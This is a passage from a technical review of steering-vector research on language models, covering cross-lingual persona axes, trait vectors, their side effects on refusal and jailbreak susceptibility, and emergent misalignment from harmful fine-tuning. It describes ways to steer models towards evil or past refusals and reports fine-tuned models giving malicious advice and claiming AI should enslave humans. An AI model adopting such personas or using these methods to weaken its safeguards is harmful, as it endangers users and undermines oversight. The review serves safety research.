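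If there is a shared component, the English direction may not be the best estimate of it. In Yoo and colleagues' data, the 29 languages other than English and Chinese had a mean cosine of 0.785 with one another, while their mean cosine with English works out to 0.747. The difference is small, and one model made all the translations together, which may have made those languages look more alike. Still, an axis averaged over many languages might work slightly better for most of them than the English one, as Aziz and colleagues' pooled harmfulness direction did for classifying prompts.

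Pooling vectors across languages doesn't help every model. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared pooled vectors with vectors from the target language alone. Pooling helped Gemma-3 in languages such as Hausa and Sundanese and did little harm in others. In Qwen-3, it reduced performance by more than 5%, even though the vectors for different languages were closely aligned. The paper attributes this to Qwen's concentration on Chinese, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

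### Why Chinese breaks the pattern

The Chinese axis resembles the English one less than expected for a language with one of the largest shares of web text in the set. Their cosine is 0.621, the lowest of any high-resource language, and the Chinese axis has an even lower mean cosine, 0.509, with the remaining 29 languages. In other respects, Chinese looks like an extreme high-resource language. Its axis is the longest of all, at 28.3 units against 23.2 for English, and its default state is closer to the English assistant end than that of any other non-English language.

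Chinese was also the only one of the nine languages in which the jailbreak produced no clearly helpful harmful answers without steering, so the rate of such answers in the other eight must have averaged over 57%. The Chinese result fits the geometry, because a default state far from every role-playing state would make a model hard to push out of character. But one language can't establish the link, and extra safety training in Chinese could have caused both the distance and the resistance to the jailbreak.

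Alibaba, a Chinese company, develops Qwen, so the model has probably seen much more Chinese than the language's share of web text suggests. That could explain the length of the Chinese axis but not why it points in a different direction. Yoo and colleagues propose that the Chinese assistant has an added rule-following component, because Qwen models decline or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese while keeping the underlying knowledge. They cite the word "adherence", which the Jacobian lens places at the assistant end of the Chinese axis, with "really" at the other end.

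This reading is rather selective. The words at the assistant end also include two with sexual meanings, one of them Spanish. Those at the other end include "pretty", "funny" and "guys", which could just as well reflect a difference between formal and casual speech. A better test would use models made outside China, such as Gemma and Llama. If political training is responsible, the Chinese axis should follow the general trend in those models.

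### Evil and personality vectors

The Assistant Axis covers a whole character, but researchers have also transferred vectors for single traits between languages. There is more evidence that these vectors transfer than that they give precise control. According to Yoo and colleagues' summary, Kim and Kang's *Cross-lingual transfer of evil vectors is directionally asymmetric* (2026) found that evil vectors, which are persona vectors for malice, transfer more effectively from high-resource to low-resource languages than the other way round. Similarly, the Bashkir and Tajik refusal directions in Ivanova's experiments transferred poorly to English.

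As in the invented example, cosine can't account for such an asymmetry, but a shared component could. If the English vector lies closer to that component than the Swahili vector does, adding the English vector will move a Swahili response further along the component than adding the Swahili vector will move an English response. Vectors from low-resource languages also tend to be shorter, which could have the same effect if researchers add the vectors without rescaling them. The asymmetry helps anyone who applies an English evil vector in a language with little data, whether they subtract it to make the model safer or add it to make the model more harmful.

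A personality vector in the sense of Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, is a different object: a change to the model's weights instead of a direction in its activations. Sun and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on English dialogues showing a high or low level of one trait, such as extraversion, and subtracted the original weights from the trained ones. They then added the result to a version of Llama that others had adapted to Korean:

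new weights = original + 0.6 × (Korean − original) + 1.4 × (trait − original)

Before adding the differences, the researchers randomly dropped some entries and enlarged the rest, which reduces interference between the differences. They then interviewed the merged model in Korean using a personality questionnaire, and did a similar test with a Chinese version of Llama. A GPT model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for extraversion. The English row is for models trained directly on each level of the trait, which is equivalent to adding the vector at a strength of 1.

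| Language version | No trait vector | High extraversion | Low extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.80 | 4.48 | 1.95 |
| Korean | 3.15 | 4.44 | 3.00 |
| Chinese | 2.25 | 3.75 | 2.13 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode traits and not English wording, since every score moved in the intended direction. The results for the high-extraversion vector support this well, with scores rising by 1.29 points in Korean and 1.50 in Chinese, compared with 1.68 in English. The low-extraversion vector lowered scores by 0.85 in English but only 0.15 in Korean and 0.12 in Chinese, despite the higher strength of 1.4. Korean and Chinese scores both had more than a point left to fall, so the bottom of the scale doesn't explain the small drops. A team that tested only the high-extraversion vector would therefore have been far too confident that the low one works across languages.

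Ordinary training on English, without any merging, can also change a trait in another language. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on English data alone to stop telling users what they want to hear. On Chinese translations of the test questions, the model's average sycophancy rate fell from 97.5% to 75.2%. It fell 36 points on political questions but only 12 on philosophical ones, so the amount of carryover depended on the topic as well as the language.

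## Steering one character trait and its effect on others

Carryover between traits can be harmful as well as useful. A team that subtracts a sycophancy vector would want the model to flatter less as well as agree less with false claims, but not to become rude or start answering harmful requests. Steering one trait affects other traits and the model's safety, often in ways the traits' names don't suggest.

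### From a description to a vector

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, build persona vectors with a procedure that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A strong language model turns a short description of the trait into five pairs of instructions, which either encourage or suppress it, along with 40 questions and a scoring guide. The model under study answers half the questions under both kinds of instruction. Averaging its activations over the responses gives

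v = mean of h over responses that show the trait − mean of h over responses that don't

The researchers then add αv at one layer while the model answers the other 20 questions, and a judge model scores the trait in each answer from 0 to 100.

The subtraction keeps every average difference between the two sets of responses, whether or not it belongs to the trait. Suppose responses written under an "evil" instruction are also ruder and contain fewer refusals. If these properties add up in the activations, then

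v ≈ (difference in malice) × a + (difference in rudeness) × b + (difference in refusing) × c + …

where a, b and c are the directions for the three properties. A property drops out only if it is equally common in both sets. Collecting more responses reduces random noise but leaves these terms as they are.

The choice of prompts affects what a vector represents. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, 2026) built evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, and tested each vector on all three. The vector from dialogues raised evil scores by 18.8 points in dialogues but by only 3.7 in stories, an increase that could be due to chance. The responses they used to build the evil vectors rarely showed harm done out of wounded pride or idealism, so the vectors may not represent those kinds of evil well.

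Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering vectors are unreliable even for the behaviours they are meant to control, and that many behaviours hardly respond to steering. So when one trait's vector leaves another trait unchanged, the two may be independent, or the second may be hard to steer with any vector.

### Ten vectors for five personality dimensions

Feng and colleagues extracted vectors from Qwen2.5-7B for both ends of each of the Big Five, the standard personality dimensions in psychology. The table shows how strongly the model expressed each trait at different steering strengths. The last column shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely at strength +1. Without steering, that figure was 25.3%.

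| Trait | Score at −1 | No steering | +1 | +2 | Unsafe answers at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 | 29.8% |
| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 | 20.5% |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 24.9% |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | 29.1% |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 26.5% |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 24.0% |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 | 24.1% |
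| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 25.9% |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | 21.1% |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 | 25.0% |

Some of the vectors are far from orthogonal, although Feng and colleagues call them approximately orthogonal. The vectors for calm and dependable have a cosine similarity of 0.751, an angle of about 41°. The similarity is 0.635 for outgoing and careless, 0.601 for nervous and careless, and −0.714 for calm and careless. Feng and colleagues attribute these values to associations and stereotypes in the training text.

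The behavioural spillover was smaller than expected from the cosines. If the nervous and careless vectors were equally long, and carelessness depended only on position along the careless vector, adding the nervous vector at strength 2 would have the same effect on carelessness as adding the careless vector at strength 1.2. The careless vector raised carelessness to 83.8 at strength 1, but the nervous vector at strength 2 raised it from 2.8 to just 18.2, while raising nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8. Much of what the two vectors share probably has little to do with careless behaviour.

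In a second test, Feng and colleagues kept the outgoing vector at strength 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. Spillover between calm and dependability would be harder to detect by adding either vector, because the model scores above 93 on both traits without steering and has little room to rise. Subtracting the calm vector would show whether dependability falls too.

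In the paper's example, adding the inventive and nervous vectors, each at strength 1, produced scores of 87.9 for inventiveness and 44.8 for nervousness, close to what each vector produced alone. Carelessness rose to 11.2, which equals the baseline of 2.8 plus the vectors' separate side effects of 0.7 and 7.7.

The effects on safety are harder to predict. The inventive vector increased unsafe answers the most, although creativity sounds harmless. The self-interested vector had little effect on safety, but it also produced little selfishness. The nervous and careless vectors moved safety in opposite directions despite their cosine of 0.601. This is not surprising geometrically, because two vectors 53° apart can have components of opposite sign along a third direction. However, the changes are only a few percentage points, and no margins of error are reported.

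### Fifty-three traits, alone and in pairs

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They raised the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 and averaged the change in score over several layers. A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points, and as steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. It counted as intractable if it started below 70 and gained less than 10, or if the method produced no usable vector.

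| Kind of trait | Number | Qwen3-8B: steerable, natural, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable, natural, intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's manner | 17 | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| General character | 19 | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 5 |
| Primary-school teaching | 8 | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Carrying out tasks | 9 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

Evil is one of the intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b, which refused to write examples of it. The largest gains came from styles such as hyperbole, impoliteness, sycophancy and hallucination. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering acts more on departures from a model's defaults than on the defaults themselves.

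That conclusion partly follows from how they measured it. A trait that starts at 90 can't gain more than 10 points, so it counts as natural however well its vector works. The main experiments also only strengthened traits, although weakening default traits is more worrying for safety. Subtracting the calm vector in Feng and colleagues' experiment lowered calmness from 96.1 to 54.8, so steering can weaken at least some defaults considerably.

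Zeng and colleagues also tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both traits' steering vectors at strength 2.5. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. In dominant pairs, one trait stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points. In destructive pairs, both fell by more than 20 points.

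| Pair | Number | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |

No pair with a natural trait was destructive, but all 51 such pairs involve the same three natural traits, so this is weaker evidence for a general rule than it looks. Similar vectors were not safer to combine. The mean cosine was highest in destructive pairs, at 0.24, compared with 0.13 in constructive pairs and −0.02 in dominant pairs. Evil and sarcastic, for instance, weakened each other.

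Some of this interference may come from the total steering strength. Two equally long vectors with a cosine of 0.24 add up to a vector about 1.6 times as long as either, and strength 2.5 is already high. Feng and colleagues found orderly sums at strength 1. Comparing the pairs with a trait vector plus a random vector of the same length would show how much of the interference comes from steering the model too strongly, but Zeng and colleagues didn't do this. The pairs also don't show how the evil vector affects sarcasm on its own.

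### Borrowing a vector from another version of the model

The original gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples Zeng and colleagues needed to get an evil vector, so they used Amoral-GPT-OSS, a public variant trained to put completing a task above honesty and consent. The variant's evil responses averaged 55.6 on the evil scale, compared with 3.8 for its contrasting responses. When they added the resulting vector to the original model at each of 13 layers, the highest average score was 61.6.

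The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum of 48.6 possible with this average on a 0–100 scale, so most answers must have scored near one end or the other. When the model still refused, it had typically written in its reasoning that its answer was becoming harmful, and then changed course. The experiment had no random-vector control, so some of the effect could come from disturbing the model. Still, a model's refusal to display a trait evidently doesn't prevent someone with access to the weights from steering it towards that trait. A safety team could also use such a vector to detect or subtract the trait, but Zeng and colleagues tested only adding the vector.

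Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked at a much longer gap between versions. They took vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from 17 checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-3-7B during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Early copies can't follow instructions, so the prompts described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. The researchers then steered the finished assistant with

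h′ = h + c × μ × v / |v|

where μ is the typical length of an activation in the model being steered. A given c therefore means the same relative push in every version.

Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, when the model can't yet write coherently enough for the method to work. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet they still steered the finished assistant. As with the English and Swahili versions of the Assistant Axis, low cosine similarity didn't prevent transfer.

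The strength carried over less well than the direction. Vectors from later checkpoints generally worked better on the finished model. Later preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, reduced the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors in particular. In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant, while the other traits transferred better. A team that updates its model would therefore need to recheck the strength and, for some traits, the vector.

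### Side effects on other safety behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (2026), by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, measures side effects on a much wider range of behaviours. The benchmark covers nine areas with 18 datasets, including refusal, bias, hallucination, reasoning, moral judgement and social behaviours such as sycophancy. Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods, aiming to remove refusals or to reduce one of two kinds of hallucination or two kinds of bias. They then tested every other area. With y as the score on a dataset,

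effectiveness = average of (y_steered − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √(average of (y_steered − y)² over the other datasets)

Entanglement includes improvements as well as losses, and a few large changes can dominate it. If the score on one of ten datasets changes by 30 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is 9.5 points.

Side effects were largest on social behaviours and on moral and political judgement, where entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two models. Entanglement stayed below 2% for reasoning, so a team that checks only for lost ability could miss most of the side effects. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and removing refusals lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama.

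The side effects of a helpful intervention matter more to a safety team than those of removing refusals, which is an attack. Siu and colleagues also found that steering Llama to avoid answers that contradict the supplied text left it partly jailbroken, more openly biased and worse at moral questions. This happened even with conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt resembles the intended kind. Conditional steering generally reduced side effects, but it worked poorly for bias, often intervening when it shouldn't have, because bias prompts looked too much like ordinary ones.

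Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, designed a test that separates side effects by how closely they relate to the target. They steered models of up to 8 billion parameters to stop needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Besides the effect on such requests, they measured three things:

- **General specificity** is whether the model keeps its fluency, knowledge and mathematical ability.
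- **Control specificity** is whether it still refuses plainly harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity** is whether it still refuses them when a jailbreak precedes the request.

All five steering methods reduced needless refusals, and the models largely kept their abilities and their refusals of direct harmful requests. But they became significantly easier to jailbreak, even when the researchers built the vector to preserve true refusals, for example by making it orthogonal to a direction for those refusals. Steering models to trust the supplied text over their own memory had a similar hidden side effect, which was that irrelevant or misleading text influenced them more.

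The bell-curve model used earlier for Korean and Yoruba could explain this. Suppose steering moves every prompt half a standard deviation towards compliance. If the model answered 1% of plain harmful requests beforehand, it now answers 3.4%, which a team might accept. If it answered 30% of jailbreak prompts, it now answers 49%. The same shift has a larger effect on jailbreak prompts because more of them were already close to the refusal threshold. A vector that contrasts answers with refusals, as theirs did, could easily push the model towards compliance in this way.

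Steering vectors for traits unrelated to refusal can also change how often models comply with harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested trait vectors in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. When harmful requests were plain, steering usually changed their success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, it often raised the rate by more than 30 points. Across all conditions, the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. Sycophancy vectors generally raised the success rate, while vectors for hostility to LGBTQ people and for coordinating with other AIs lowered it.

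The cosine between a trait vector and the refusal direction predicted these changes well. For attacks that dictate the start of the reply, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models but about zero in the smallest, Qwen 3B. The reported significance levels imply that each correlation was calculated from only about nine vectors. This cosine probably predicts changes better than the cosines between personality traits do because the researchers chose the refusal direction for its ability to control refusal.

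Matching the texts more closely didn't prevent the overlap. Li and colleagues built their vectors from multiple-choice prompts that differed only in the answer letter, so they didn't differ in length or style. But the letter stands for an answer with a meaning, and choosing a sycophantic answer may involve some of the same internal features as complying with a request.

### Reducing the safety cost

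The obvious remedy is to remove the refusal direction from the trait vector before using it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that this helps only a little, and developed a method that learns which direction to remove. With r as a direction of length one, the new vector is

v* = v − (v · r)r

They choose r to make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one. r must also keep the model's answers to prompts about the trait close to those under the original vector, without increasing refusals of harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over seven attack settings and the vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness.

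| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The new vectors had 105%, 88% and 113% of the original effect on the traits, with the models in the same order. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the refusal rate stayed within 3.2 percentage points of the unsteered rate. The gains also held for three kinds of attack not used in the learning. However, in view of Tan and colleagues' findings, Li and Kasneci had picked the three behaviours because they respond best to steering, so the method may work less well on traits that are harder to steer.

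These results show convincingly that the safety cost can be reduced. Li and Kasneci also describe it as a separable part of the vector, which is harder to establish, because removing a learned direction can add something that wasn't there before. Suppose the first of two numbers strengthens a trait and the second weakens refusal. The vector v = (1, 0) doesn't affect refusal at all. Removing r = (0.28, 0.96) from it gives

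v* = (1, 0) − 0.28 × (0.28, 0.96) ≈ (0.92, −0.27)

The new vector keeps 92% of the push towards the trait and also strengthens refusal. Something similar may explain why both Qwen models became safer than they were without steering, because only removing a harmful component wouldn't do that.

The limits on the learning matter for the same reason. With both limits in place, the corrigibility vector in Llama led to a rate of needless refusals 1.8 percentage points below the unsteered rate. Without the limit on needless refusals, the rate was 13 points above the unsteered rate, and without either limit it was 50 points above. A useful comparison would be to add a little of the ordinary refusal direction to the original vector, under the same two limits. If that worked as well, the gain would come mostly from a new push towards refusal, not from separating out the harmful part.

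## Misalignment learned in one domain and corrected with a direction from another

Steering one trait can change others, and so can training. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a small dataset for one task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On prompts unrelated to coding, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and claimed that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when Betley, Tan and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

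Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. Models can learn to give such advice without becoming broadly misaligned, but Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and more efficient than the narrow one.

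If all these models become misaligned along the same direction, a safety team could build a correction from one of them and use it on the others, including a model whose bad training data the team never found. The evidence for this is good when the bad data are all advice, but much more mixed when they also include code or profanity.

### One direction removed from several models

The best-known positive result comes from Soligo and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different harmful datasets, keeping the original weights fixed and training a compact addition to them. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction as a difference in means, which Nadaf describes as a contrast between the misaligned model and the original model. The cosine similarity between any two copies' directions was above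 0.8 in all but four layers.

Soligo and colleagues then took one copy's direction from layer 24 and ablated it at every layer. By Nadaf's account, this lowered the share of misaligned answers in the source model from 17% to 0.25%, a reduction of about 98%. Ablating it at layer 24 alone lowered the share to 4%. In two models fine-tuned on other data, ablating the same direction removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment, so the correction largely carried over. Soligo and colleagues cautioned that success with one direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

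Later measurements support the overlap. Nadaf found that medical, financial and sports fine-tuning shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-14B in similar ways, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (Arturi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the weight changes from different harmful datasets were also fairly similar.

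Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. For each fine-tuned model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output.

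| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three shared heads do the same job in each model by swapping the heads' outputs between models. An output from another model restored between 59% and 119% of the original output's effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The heads are therefore at least partly interchangeable, although the test used only nine prompts.

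### When one model learned from advice and another from code

The medical, financial and sports datasets share a format as well as harmful content. In each, a user asks for advice and the assistant gives a bad answer. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether misalignment directions remain similar when the format changes. They compared models fine-tuned on advice with models fine-tuned on code, and also rewrote some of the advice as code while keeping its content. For example, a question about donating blood became a request to complete a function that decides who may donate. The table gives cosines between misalignment directions, averaged over layers.

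| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

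The directions for unpopular music tastes and medical advice are as similar as those for medical and financial advice, even though music and medicine have little in common. Rewriting the medical data as code while keeping the bad advice reduces the similarity to 0.46. Format evidently accounts for much of the similarity between directions.

The correction also failed to carry over. The Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the direction from that model lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the one from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%, more than three times the original rate.

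Two unrelated directions should leave each other alone, so the increase needs an explanation. One possibility is that each direction mixes misalignment with format. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, one for misalignment and one that is higher for advice than for code. Let the medical direction be (1, 1) and the code direction (1, −1). Their cosine is 0, although both contain the same amount of misalignment. If the medical model's typical answer sits at (1, 2), then ablation gives

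medical direction removed: (1, 2) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5)

code direction removed: (1, 2) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (1.5, 1.5)

Removing the code direction raises misalignment from 1 to 1.5. Because the answer was advice, its value along that direction was negative, and removing the direction raised that value to zero. Subtracting a small fixed amount of the code direction would have lowered misalignment instead. Setting the value to its average in the original model instead of zero would test this explanation in Olmo.

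The comparison also covers only one pair of fine-tunes and has no random-direction control. It doesn't show whether the code direction repairs the code model itself. If the direction doesn't repair that model, it may simply be a poor one.

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Instructing a model to be evil produced no consistent pattern of this kind. This is strong evidence that the training data affect which prompts produce misaligned answers, but a shared feature could still produce those answers when a prompt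 is close enough to the training data.

### Finance, medicine, sports and profanity

In a draft analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2025, Hunter examined whether misaligned models all share one direction or whether different pairs share different ones. Hunter compared six steering vectors from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Another group had trained the finance, sports and medical models, a third party had replicated the medical one, and Hunter had trained one model on profane but otherwise helpful answers and another on malicious data.

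The vectors formed three clusters. The cosine was 0.853 between the two medical vectors, 0.746 between finance and sports, and 0.412 between profanity and malice. Cosines between clusters were near zero or negative, such as −0.235 between medical and profanity. The average medical vector and the average of the profanity and malice vectors were 100.2° apart. Hunter concludes that misalignment has several independent mechanisms and no shared core.

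One of Hunter's tests can't support that conclusion. It checks whether three vectors lie in a plane, in which case the largest of the three angles between them equals the sum of the other two, or all three add up to 360°. The finance, sports and medicine vectors failed this test by a wide margin. But vectors can share a direction exactly without lying in a plane. For example, if three vectors each consist of the same common part plus an equally large part of their own, with all these parts at right angles, every pair is 60° apart and the test fails. The negative cosines are better evidence, although they could also arise if the vectors have a shared part and opposing parts for format or style.

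The separation of medicine from finance and sports also conflicts with the similarities above 0.8 that Soligo and colleagues reported, possibly because the two studies started from different models. Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it worked best, and these layers varied slightly. Directions can change from one layer to the next, so this could make the vectors look less alike than they are.

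Cosine similarity predicted the cross-model results poorly and, as with the Assistant Axis, low values didn't rule out transfer. Hunter's vectors were 57% to 64% effective on the other group's models, while that group's vectors were only 12% to 15% effective on Hunter's. Hunter suggests that training on profanity changes the model's character more fundamentally, or that questions drawn from random Wikipedia topics gave a more general vector. These tests made models worse, so they don't show that a correction would carry over.

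The post is a late draft, and its introduction still describes a dominant shared component, which its results contradict. The experiments use only one training run per condition and one family of models. The profanity model is also an odd choice for testing whether misalignment has a common cause, because Hunter had earlier found that such models are verbally aggressive but mostly still helpful.

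### Features that misaligned models have in common

A whole direction mixes everything that fine-tuning changed, so two directions can look unrelated even if they share an important part. Sparse autoencoders are one way to separate the parts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most on 44 test prompts, and steered with each to see which changed behaviour.

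Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that assign the model a persona. It was more active in every misaligned model examined, and its change in activation perfectly separated those models from the aligned ones. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features returned misaligned models nearly to their original rates of misalignment.

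The models still differed in which of the ten features became active. Training on obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement, and training on insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, although a sarcasm feature could produce those errors. The models seem to share a common core of misalignment, with additions that depend on the training data. If so, a correction aimed only at the core would leave some of the additions in place.

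Wang and colleagues ranked their features using several misaligned models together, so they didn't test a correction built on one domain alone. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did. They found 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the original model with one fine-tuned on bad financial advice, and kept only features that could both cause and reduce misalignment when used for steering. They then fine-tuned new copies of the model on other kinds of bad data, with a penalty on those features:

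total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × blocking loss

For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the blocking loss is the square of any rise above its activation in the original model, and falls are not penalized. The rule is reversed for features that misalignment weakens. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Penalising the finance features reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six target domains, including health, law and insecure code. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models still learned to give bad answers in the domain they were trained on nearly as well as without the penalty. Penalising random features worked much less well or not at all. This is the strongest evidence that a safety intervention built on one kind of bad data can work on others, and it suggests that code and advice share more than the cosines between their whole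 directions imply.

### Preventing misalignment and repairing it afterwards

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more than one pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned despite the blocking, even under strong penalties. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could now control it. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower. The finance features evidently cover the first way training produces misalignment, but not every way it can.

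Nadaf found a similar gap between prevention and repair with directions taken from a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on identical answers under instructions that described the speaker as reckless or cautious. The differences in activations between the two instructions gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would. Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace left them at 27.5%. Removing the shared subspace only after fine-tuning eliminated 36% of the misalignment.

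That is much less than the 78% to 98% in the experiments by Soligo and colleagues, whose direction came from a model that was already misaligned. The questions and judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but directions from such models may work better. Nadaf's prevention also had a serious drawback, because the model no longer learned the bad advice in its training data at all. The procedure may therefore have removed the model's ability to portray any bad character, not just its misalignment.

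The kind of intervention matters too. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misalignment direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to the model learning to compensate for the steering. A direction that works for ablation may not work for subtraction, and either method may fail at a different stage of training.

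Further training on good data, even from another domain, can correct a misaligned model without using a direction. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.1% after the same amount of training on secure code. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

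Stopping training early may sometimes make a correction unnecessary. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that, in a study of 12 open models, misalignment appeared late in training, after a model had nearly finished learning the task. In the medical fine-tunes, stopping early avoided a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

### Misalignment that the usual questions miss

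Most of these experiments measure success by a single rate of misaligned answers, often on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items and leaving out those that resembled the training data. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each. For each behaviour, they scored the increase in harm after fine-tuning as a share of the largest increase possible, much as Ivanova's Δ does for compliance.

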